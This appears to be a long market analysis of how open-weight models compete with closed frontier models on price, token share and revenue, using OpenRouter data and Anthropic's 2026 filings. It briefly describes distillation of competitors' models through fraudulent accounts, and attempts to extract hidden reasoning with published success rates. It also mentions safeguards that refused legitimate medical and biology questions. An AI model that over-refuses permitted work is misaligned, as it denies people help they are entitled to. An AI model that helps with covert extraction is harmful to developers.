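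Part of the variation is a cycle that SemiAnalysis describes, in which a leading developer jumps ahead, the others work out how it did so, and the gap shrinks until the next jump. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to three, according to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). By 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Dborin's *Prediction* had extended the trend lines and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

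### Why following costs less than leading

A developer that follows a leader saves money because the leader has already shown what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments and much less on final training runs. Followers can skip some of the experiments that failed. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed within months, some using several times less computing for training.

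The savings from copying are limited. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. A follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need to train its own model, which Epoch supposes might take three months. Leaders can copy followers too, and more easily when the followers publish their weights. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch doubts that copied methods can make up for that difference.

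### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one many questions and uses its answers as training examples. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most of the dispute concerns companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of service.

Distilling a model takes little data. Epoch reports that DeepSeek R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, and thinks MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's late-2025 price of $15 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. That is tiny compared with the cost of building a frontier model, although a company must still pay for the computing to train on the data.

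Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs by a factor of several, which is less than the tenfold gap the follower would have to close. Smaller copies also perform worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

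In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical records. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the House of Representatives, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

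Nobody has tested these claims in court, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. According to 佘, a Moonshot representative replied that K3 improved mainly because of the company's own architecture (the model's internal design), not copying. This doesn't rule out that distilled data helped. The newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concluded that distillation contributed to K3 only "to a relatively small degree", if at all.

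佘 considers K3.1 Pro further evidence for this view, because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training on top (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so Moonshot could have used data it had collected earlier.

There is also a technical reason to expect distillation to fall short on long tasks. A copy learns from the situations its teacher got into, but in use its own mistakes can lead it into situations where it has no examples to follow. In Taboga's formula, a copy that departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step has a 1 − (1 − ε)^T chance of departing at least once in T steps. With a 1 percent chance at each step, that comes to about 10 percent over ten steps, 63 percent over 100 and more than 99 percent over 500.

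The formula assumes that departures are independent and doesn't account for how much harm each one does. Models that learn by trial and error practise recovering from their own mistakes. A follower therefore needs to do some of this expensive trial-and-error training itself, as Epoch also concludes. Distillation may explain more of a follower's score on short test questions than of its ability to finish a day's programming work.

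Developers are also making their models harder to copy. Many reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, which are more useful for training than the final answers, so developers hide or summarise them. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across groups of accounts and shares what it finds with other companies. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar mix of model training, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and 0.2 percent of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

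Those tests cover only one way of copying, and a competitor can still train on the answers. But if the defences lengthened the gap by even two months, the developer in the example would gain $480 million.

### What did DeepSeek R1 cost to train?

Much of the belief that followers can build models very cheaply comes from two figures for DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its base model, V3, at $5.576 million. A later peer-reviewed account put the final stage, which turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, at about $294,000. For comparison, Taboga cites Stanford University estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

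The $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and trial runs, which use most of the computing. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint American security advisory, calls the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The advisory is careless in places. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied for V3 and R1, although Anthropic released that model eight months after R1.

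Epoch also considers many claims about R1's cheapness overstated. It still estimates that R1 used about a tenth of the training computation of OpenAI's o1, but its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. R1 was probably much cheaper than its American rivals, though the gap was smaller than the headline figure suggested. Moonshot made no comparable claim about K3.

The training cost has no direct effect on the price cap. A host that downloads R1 pays nothing towards its training, so its price would be the same whether DeepSeek had spent $6 million or $600 million. Cheap training does make it easier for developers to keep giving models away.

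### How fast do prices fall?

In *The Price of Progress*, MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of quality falls. They calculated the cost of running a whole set of test questions, because newer models often use more tokens and posted token prices alone would be misleading. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch, by the lowest price on offer, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website between April 2024 and November 2025.

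They then fitted the equation

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time)

in which the score is on a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ shows how cost changes over time among models with the same score. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a customer has little reason to buy the others.

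| Test | Yearly fall in cost, all models | 90% confidence range | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| Software repair | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too little data |

The software figure is too uncertain to show that prices fell at all. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the price of a given quality falls fivefold a year, it drops by about a third in three months, and if it falls tenfold, it drops by about 44 percent.

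Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate falling costs from shrinking margins by looking only at open-weight models, reasoning that hosts can't charge much more than the chips cost. On the science questions, open-weight prices fell almost as fast as prices overall, so lower running costs explain most of the decline. In mathematics, overall prices fell about two and a half times as fast as open-weight prices. Competition may have squeezed closed developers' margins there, though the confidence ranges overlap. The researchers attribute the largest part of the decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

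The cost of using the best model rose over the same period, by between three and 18 times a year depending on the test. If each token becomes ten times cheaper but the best result requires a hundred times as many, the bill is ten times larger. Interconnects describes the same pattern in the market, where the cost of a task drops sharply once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. The developer in the example earns its $400 million a month from those newer tasks and has to keep finding more of them.

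### Price per token and cost per task

Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. The price difference is much smaller between models that are close in ability. Although R1 cost only $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview (about 27 times as much), Kimi K3 cost $3 and $15.

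K3 also generated about 130 million output tokens in the Artificial Analysis tests, roughly twice the median of about 63 million for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens accounted for about $1,950 of the $2,437 total cost. Taboga compares the full cost of the tests for six models.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of running all the tests | Output tokens per second |
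|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 | 52 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29 percent less. K3 was also the slowest of the six models. Investors noticed that it was no bargain and reacted differently than they had to R1.

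GLM-5.2 fits Wood's argument better. It cost about a fifth as much to test as Claude Opus 4.8, so the "quarter of the cost per token" that he repeated in June was roughly right. However, it scored about five points below the best closed model. The cheapest of the six was Grok 4.5, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, so the pressure on prices does not come only from open weights.

Prices have fallen again with Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI had released Sol the month before, so Moonshot was matching a price that a closed developer had already set. Moonshot also sells a version that runs two to three times faster for twice the price, the same as Opus 5.5.

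Moonshot was still the only seller of K3.1 Pro when Willison listed these prices in October. Other hosts could not download it until 4 November, and the price they settle on will show how far below $10 the cap is.

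## How much of the market have open-weight models taken?

Cheaper open-weight models threaten closed developers only if customers switch to them. The fullest public record of whether they have comes from OpenRouter, the marketplace whose token counts Wood cites. It sells access to both kinds of model through one account, so customers can easily switch between them.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

Taboga used OpenRouter's data to track the closed models of four American developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the week of January 2025 when DeepSeek released R1, these models processed 64 percent of all tokens on the marketplace. A year later they still processed 62 percent, but by the week of 20 July 2026 their share had dropped to 23 percent. Their volume rose nearly fortyfold over those eighteen months, while total traffic grew about 110-fold.

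OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) extends the data to the end of November and compares all closed models with all open-weight ones, regardless of developer. 董 (2026), in *72%的Token消耗却仅占27%的支出*, reports September figures for the same comparison, which Bobby Molavi of Goldman Sachs took from OpenRouter.

| Week beginning | All tokens, in trillions | Closed models' share | Closed models' tokens, in trillions | Closed models counted |
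|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 64% | 0.34 | Four American developers |
| 1 December 2025 | 5.4 | 69% | 3.7 | All |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 62% | 4.61 | Four American developers |
| 20 July 2026 | 58 | 23% | 13.19 | Four American developers |
| Mid-September 2026 | 128.4 | 28% | 36 | All |
| 23 November 2026 | 250 | 22% | 55 | All |

The apparent recovery from 23 to 28 percent between July and September may be due only to the wider definition. Under that definition, closed models' share of tokens fell from 69 to 22 percent in a year, while their volume rose about fifteenfold.

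Price alone does not easily explain the timing of the shift. R1 was very cheap, yet closed models' share barely changed in the year after its release. OpenRouter attributes the shift to the spread of agents, which are systems that call a model many times and use other software to finish one task. In January and February 2026, only a few developers had models that could do this well. Open-weight models then became good enough, and customers used them for agents on a very large scale.

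OpenRouter identifies agents by the behaviour of API keys, the credentials that customers' software sends with each request. It scores each key on seven signals, such as how often it uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. By November, agentic keys sent 79 percent of tokens, up from 19 percent in December 2025. The label describes only behaviour, so a person may be closely supervising an agentic key.

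Agents use so many tokens because they typically resend earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step. OpenRouter found that requests from keys it classes as agentic averaged 86,200 tokens in October, while those from keys it classes as human averaged about 3,500. Token counts therefore give a few long-running programs far more weight than many people typing questions.

The open-weight total also depends heavily on one company. DeepSeek accounted for 46 percent of open-weight tokens over the year to November, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Seven Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, accounted for 83 percent over the year and 87 percent in the last eight weeks. In the week ending 22 November, one DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*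 (2026).

### Why Jefferies' count looks more extreme

The fivefold lead of the top Chinese models in mid-July comes from Wood's July note. According to IANS, Wood cited 36.39 trillion tokens for those models and 7.39 trillion for the leading American models in the week ending 19 July. A fuller count, in 金融界's *中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026), gives a lead of less than two to one, with Chinese models at 63.5 percent of the marketplace and American models at 35.5 percent over the 28 days to 26 July.

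Jefferies counted only the most-used models. OpenRouter's charts show the nine largest entries each week and group the rest under "Others", as Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) explains for its chart of developers. A company whose customers are spread over several models can drop off such a list even if its total use is large.

That happened to Anthropic in the following week, which began on 20 July. 东方财富网's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026) put the listed Chinese models at 33 trillion tokens and the listed American ones at 2.34 trillion. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus had just fallen off the list, and the only American entry left was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is itself an open-weight model. By Taboga's count, the closed models of the four large American developers processed 13.19 trillion tokens that week, but none of those models was on the list. The weekly changes that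 东方财富网 gives imply that the listed Chinese models processed about 36 trillion tokens a week earlier and the American ones 7.3 trillion, almost exactly Jefferies' figures.

Free trials inflated the Chinese total too. Tencent's Hy3 model topped the list for two weeks while a free version was available. When Tencent withdrew that version, Hy3's weekly use fell by 85 percent to 1.76 trillion tokens, so it must have processed nearly 12 trillion the week before, about a third of the Chinese total that Jefferies reported. Use of the paid version then rose to 3.94 trillion tokens, so some of those users stayed.

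Wood updated the comparison in October, with 76.12 trillion tokens for Chinese models against 14.2 trillion for American ones in the week to 27 September, according to 龙. In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111.16 trillion tokens and the three American ones 19.21 trillion. The top nine handled 62 percent of all tokens, and models outside the list handled the other 80 trillion or so. Jefferies is right that Chinese models have overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, but the ratio is a poor guide to the size of their lead because it leaves out the models below the top nine.

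### Two studies from 2025

Two groups of economists studied the same marketplace in 2025 and were puzzled that customers used open models so little.

Closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and took more than 95 percent of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). The study combined OpenRouter's prices and usage with test scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, a site where users vote between models' answers. It found that closed models cost about six times as much per token, although open models reached around 90 percent of their performance and usually caught up within three to six months. Taboga quotes average prices from the study of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, and MIT Sloan's summary puts the saving at 87 percent. Both imply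 a ratio of about eight to one, so the researchers probably averaged prices in more than one way.

Nagle and Yue estimated what this cost customers by looking for "dominated" choices, in which a customer used a closed model that scored lower and cost more than an available open one. They then calculated how much customers would have saved by switching.

1. On OpenRouter alone, the savings came to between $104 million and $146 million for 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of everything customers spent there.
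2. To extend this to the whole market, the researchers needed its size. They used three estimates: $35.1 billion from a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, $42.7 billion from Google's published token volumes, and $60.4 billion from OpenAI's estimated revenue from developers.
3. The resulting savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year. Their preferred figure was $24.8 billion, based on the Menlo estimate.

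The reverse calculation, which moved users of open models to closed ones, produced gains of only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

The $24.8 billion is best read as the value to customers of everything the study could not measure. A closed model may score lower on tests and charge more per token but still be the better purchase, because it is more reliable, works with the customer's existing tools or comes with a contract the customer's lawyers accept. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, trust in a brand and aversion to foreign models as possible reasons customers stay with closed models, but could not separate their effects. They also assumed that customers elsewhere behave like those on OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 percent of the market.

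*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, found that open models cost 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Their share of tokens still stayed below 30 percent, according to a passage from the study quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. More firms were using several models, but most still concentrated their use on one.

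Demirer and colleagues also estimated short-run price elasticities just above one, which means that a 10 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 percent and leaves the seller's revenue about the same. An earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, *State of AI* (2026), found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That study compares different models at different prices, and many of the cheapest models are cheap because few people want them, so it doesn't show what happens when a good model becomes cheaper.

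Björkegren (2026) reports in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that Demirer and colleagues found that the market split between open and closed models fluctuates with their relative price and ability. In a later version of the study, the researchers add that firms were not just buying the same quality for less. According to the extract in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

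Both studies are out of date on the main point, because open-weight models' share of tokens rose from less than 30 percent in 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026. Price can't fully explain the rise, since open models were already 84 to 90 percent cheaper in 2025. The models' improved performance explains more of it, which fits the finding about capability.

Agents also made the price difference large enough to notice. At 2025 average prices and the request sizes OpenRouter measured in October 2026, a person's six-turn conversation would cost about 4 cents with a closed model and half a cent with an open one. Few companies would change suppliers to save so little. An agent's conversation averages 112 turns and would cost about $18 with a closed model and $2.20 with an open one. Actual bills are lower because sellers charge less for text the model has already processed, but the saving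 still grows with the length of the task.

### Share of tokens and share of money

A closed model's tokens cost more, so a small share of tokens can be a large share of spending. If closed models process a share *s* of tokens and cost *p* times as much per token as open ones, their share of spending is

*sp* / (*sp* + 1 − *s*)

At the 2025 prices of $1.86 and $0.23, *p* is about 8.1. Closed models with 23 percent of tokens, the share Taboga found for July 2026, would then receive about 71 percent of spending. This is only an illustration, because it applies 2025 prices to 2026 and treats the other 77 percent of tokens as open-weight, although some came from closed models by other developers. At that price ratio, closed models would receive less than half of spending only if their share of tokens fell below about 11 percent.

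OpenRouter's figures are close to the illustration. 董 reports that in the second week of September, open-weight models processed 72 percent of tokens and received 27 percent of spending. Closed models' share of spending had fallen from 89 percent in early January to 73 percent, but their share of tokens had fallen far more. In late November, closed models processed only 22 percent of tokens but still received nearly three-quarters of spending. These figures imply that a closed token cost about seven times as much as an open one in September and about ten times as much in November.

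Total spending on OpenRouter also grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. If closed models' share of that spending fell from 89 percent to about 74 percent, spending on them rose roughly sevenfold, while spending on open-weight models rose about twentyfold from a much smaller base. On this marketplace, cheap models have accounted for most of the growth in tokens without reducing what closed developers earn.

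The same data help explain the "collapse in token pricing" that Wood described in July, as quoted in Open Magazine. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 84 percent between January and November, from $0.88 to $0.14. 凤凰网科技 reports OpenRouter's estimate of the causes.

| Cause | Share of the fall in average price |
|---|---|
| More reuse of text already held in the model's cache | 33% |
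| Customers moving to cheaper open-weight models | 28% |
| A larger proportion of input tokens, which cost less than output | 16% |
| New models launching at lower prices | About 3% |

A cache stores text the model has already processed, so the model does not have to redo all the work when an agent resends it. A new input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. About half of the price fall therefore came from agents repeatedly sending the same, cheaper cached text, without anyone cutting prices. Customers moving to open-weight models caused a little over a quarter of the fall, and only that part bears on Wood's argument.

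Since early October, weekly spending has not kept pace with token use, which is less favorable for sellers. OpenRouter suggests customers may have begun to manage their AI costs more urgently.

### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter records only the requests that pass through it. According to Yicai Global, this excludes sales through developers' own services and cloud companies, models that firms run on their own servers, and consumer apps and websites. OpenRouter's data therefore leaves out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, for example, and a bank's contract with Microsoft. OpenRouter is still a modest business, with annualised revenue estimated at $140 million in July 2026 (Asplund, 2026, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*).

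Gaps in OpenRouter's data bias its figures in both directions. Developers use OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, so its customers probably switch more readily than others. A large company with a multi-year contract for a closed model has no reason to use it. But the data also leaves out companies that download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, including some of the heaviest users of open weights.

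Evidence from outside the marketplace suggests that the first bias is large. The data firm YipitData, which tracks API use of nearly two quadrillion tokens a year, found that the price customers actually paid fell by 39 percent in the second half of 2025, close to the 44 percent fall on OpenRouter. In 2026 the price fell by only 6 percent up to May. 董 explains that developers kept moving to cheaper models while large companies bought more of the expensive ones. If many large companies had been moving to open-weight models, the average price would have dropped much further. However, the YipitData figures stop in May, and Asplund dates the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter from March, so companies with slower purchasing departments may have followed later in the year.

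Surveys of enterprise spending do little to fill the gap. Nagle and Yue took one of their three totals for the market from the Menlo Ventures survey, and the largest total is 72 percent above the smallest. Because the size of the market is so uncertain, nobody can say with confidence what share open-weight models hold.

Download counts are a worse measure. Meta announced in 2024 that developers had downloaded its open-weight Llama models nearly 350 million times, a figure Björkegren cites as a sign of demand. But a download is free, and the developer may never use the model. A hosting firm can also download a model once and use it to serve thousands of customers. Open models still accounted for less than 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the year after Meta's announcement.

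### Companies that switched, and companies that use both

Lindy, a startup that makes AI assistants, is the clearest case of a complete switch. According to Taboga, it moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Larger companies have mixed open-weight and closed models. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* reports that Airbnb built its customer-service agent on 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "very good" as well as "fast and cheap". After questions from Congress, Chesky said Chinese companies had no access to Airbnb's data. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, has reportedly built versions of Moonshot's Kimi into its product, and most of its users would never notice. The Lowy Institute gives no figure for what either company saved.

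Executives describe the same split, with cheap models for routine work and expensive ones for the hardest problems. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday tasks was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, said open-weight use had surged in the second quarter of 2026 because flagship models were "too expensive". Kong sells tools for routing requests between models, so Marietti sees a lot of this traffic and benefits when companies use several suppliers.

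An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries and leave perhaps 5 percent to OpenAI or Anthropic. At the 2025 ratio of closed to open prices, 5 percent of tokens would still bring in about 30 percent of spending. To keep half of spending, closed developers would have to charge 19 times the open-model price per token. They might not need a premium that large, because the queries left to them would be the hardest, and hard queries use more tokens.

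## Can frontier developers keep charging more?

Frontier developers rarely publish accounts, but Anthropic had to when it decided to sell shares to the public. Its figures show what one leading developer earned while open-weight models were catching up. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October with accounts only up to June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter.

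### Anthropic's accounts

The figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Some figures for the first two quarters are calculated from published totals and ratios.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
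| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue left after those costs | 28% | 52% | 42% |
| Operating profit or loss | –1.7 | +1.0 | –0.6 |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. It had rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and it took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

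Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes that charge and pay in shares, fell from 19 percent to 15 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a margin of 11 percent, but that figure came from a Bloomberg report published before the amendment.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Almost $22 billion of it was an accounting charge, mostly because Anthropic's convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, rose in value along with the company. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. But the second quarter was the only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

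Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though they had seen its third-quarter loss. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed and raised $93.5 billion. Seven companies that sell chips or cloud computing, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, an example of the circular financing that Wood had warned about in June. Jefferies, Wood's employer, was one of the banks that handled the offering. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, up 17 percent, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

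Suppose shareholders eventually want a yearly profit equal to 5 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $75 billion. Anthropic would need $500 billion of revenue a year at a 15 percent margin, or $250 billion at a 30 percent margin. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, made a similar point in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. He estimated Anthropic's margin at 44 percent and thought it had to reach 70 percent to justify a valuation of $2 trillion. He probably used a broader measure than the adjusted margin, because his estimate is close to the 42 percent of revenue left after computing costs.

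### OpenAI's revenue, and prices at both companies

OpenAI's finances are harder to see. In the SemiAnalysis article *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July. Subtracting Sacra's estimate of $65 billion for Anthropic that month leaves about $35 billion for OpenAI, a rough figure because it mixes two firms' estimates. Brookhart and colleagues called OpenAI "money-burning" and thought it would have to disclose its finances to raise the capital it needed. Reports at the time suggested that it had postponed its own share sale until 2027.

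Anthropic and OpenAI are exposed to token prices to different degrees. Anthropic got 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by use, and 21 percent from subscriptions. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users and has begun testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans. Advertising income doesn't depend directly on token prices.

SemiAnalysis expected in July that Anthropic's pricing power would help it extend its lead over closed and open competitors. Since then, Anthropic has kept the price of its most expensive line unchanged and cut the prices of its cheaper lines. The table gives prices per million output tokens.

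| Model line | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $50 (Fable 5) | $50 (Fable 5.1) | None |
| Anthropic's Opus | $25 (Opus 4.8) | $20 (Opus 5.5) | –20% |
| Anthropic's Sonnet | $15 (Sonnet 4.5) | $10 (Sonnet 5.5) | –33% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $10 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | –67% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $15 (K3) | $10 (K3.1 Pro) | –33% |

The drop for Sol is exaggerated, because Sol was OpenAI's strongest line in July and Astra has since taken its place. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot all now sell a capable model for $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic can still charge five times as much for Fable, but only while cheaper models can't do the same work.

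### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Growth of 144 percent a quarter could not have lasted. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would have reached $28 billion in the third quarter and $69 billion in the fourth. But Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue than in the second quarter, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion, and that does need an explanation.

Competition from cheaper models is one thing that could stop frontier developers from charging more. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. But these complaints came during Anthropic's fastest-growing quarter, so customers can complain about the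 cost and still spend more.

Anthropic estimated that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47 percent, so price cuts account for only a small part of the slowdown.

They matter more for profit. With the extra $600 million, the adjusted margin would have been about 18 percent instead of 15 percent. The expensive short-term computing could also explain the lower margin on its own, since the margin would have stayed at 19 percent if Anthropic had paid 14 percent less for it. Both calculations are simplified, because lower prices encourage customers to use more.

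The largest customers may have held back on spending. Sacra reports that the five biggest provided about 25 percent of revenue over the nine months, but that customers outside the top five provided 79 percent in the third quarter, so the top five's share must have fallen from about 29 percent in the first half to 21 percent. If their share was the same in the first two quarters, the five spent only about 6 percent more in the third quarter than in the second, while everyone else spent over 60 percent more. Large buyers have the most to gain from a cheaper model. But the percentages are rounded, and the top five may have changed between periods.

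Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, blamed the slowdown mainly on the products. He thought Anthropic's models had been weaker in practical use for a while, because people disliked three successive versions of Opus and because Fable had problems with data retention. He also mentioned claims that customers use less in the third quarter, and how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. But Astra came out only in September, so it can't explain much of a quarter that began in July.

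In early September, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and its restricted sister model, Mythos, to address complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic said that safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often.

Limited capacity may also have played a part. A company that is losing customers has little reason to pay extra for computing at short notice, so the $5 billion suggests that demand still exceeded supply. However, Anthropic also uses computing to train models and run experiments, which weakens this evidence.

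Some of the competition came from other closed models. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. In the week to 18 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth.

Model quality and competition from other closed developers explain the third quarter better than a loss of customers to open-weight models. Cheap models probably affected prices more than customer numbers, but Anthropic's figures do not separate discounts given to keep a customer from cuts it would have made anyway. Its net revenue retention, which compares customers' current spending with their own spending a year earlier, was about 900 percent at the end of September. That measure covers a whole year, so customers who began to leave in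 August would barely affect it.

The fourth quarter will be a better test. At October's pace, revenue would total $20 billion for the quarter, 18 percent more than in the third. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up. Anthropic told investors it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, but companies selling shares routinely give such warnings.

### What customers buy besides the weights

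Price cannot be all that matters to customers, since most have not left for cheaper open-weight models. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The other parts are complementary assets, the things customers need besides the model, which a rival cannot obtain by publishing weights.

**Tools.** A harness is the software around a model that writes its prompts, lets it run code or search files, and handles its failures. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits Claude Code with 54 percent of enterprise coding and says companies have built it into their testing and compliance systems. PitchBook thinks a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, while switching costs last longer.

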